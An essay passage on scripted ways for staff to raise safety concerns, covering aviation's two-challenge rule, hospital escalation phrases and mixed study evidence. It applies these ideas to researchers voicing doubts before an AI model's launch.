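Airlines and hospitals have tried to help people speak up by giving them words to use. In 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear fault, and ten people died. The other two men in the cockpit had mentioned the fuel but had not pressed the point. Investigators recommended training junior crew to be more assertive, and airlines developed what became crew resource management. One of its conventions is the two-challenge rule, under which a pilot who gets no adequate response to a concern states it again and takes over if the second challenge also fails.

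American hospitals teach staff to raise a concern in stages. A nurse says first that she is concerned, then that she is uncomfortable, and finally that this is a safety issue. The first two phrases report her own state of mind, so nobody can reasonably ask her to prove them. This lets her get around the data rule without inventing evidence. Colleagues who have had the same training know that the third phrase means stop.

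The evidence that such training works is mixed. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of crew resource management in 2001. Crews generally liked the training, and it often changed their attitudes and behaviour, but the studies could not establish that it made flying safer. Accidents are so rare that an effect on them would be hard to detect. In medicine, Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned practising anaesthetists to take a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who took it beforehand did not speak up significantly more. The meta-analysis that Lainidi and colleagues cite also had disappointing results. Knowing what to say does not seem to be the main obstacle, at least for experienced doctors.

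The scripts were also designed for emergencies in which the right action is obvious. A pilot who takes over knows that the aircraft needs to land. If a researcher said only that she was uncomfortable with a model, her colleagues wouldn't know what to do. She would need to add a request, such as "I can't demonstrate this yet, and I'd like two days with the transcripts before we decide," so that they know how weak her evidence is and how little she is asking for.

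Unlike a phrase alone, the two-challenge rule also binds the listener. A company could copy that part by agreeing beforehand to grant anyone on a launch team a two-day delay once a year, without proof. The limit would make people choose their concerns with some care, and the project head would know the longest delay any one person could cause.
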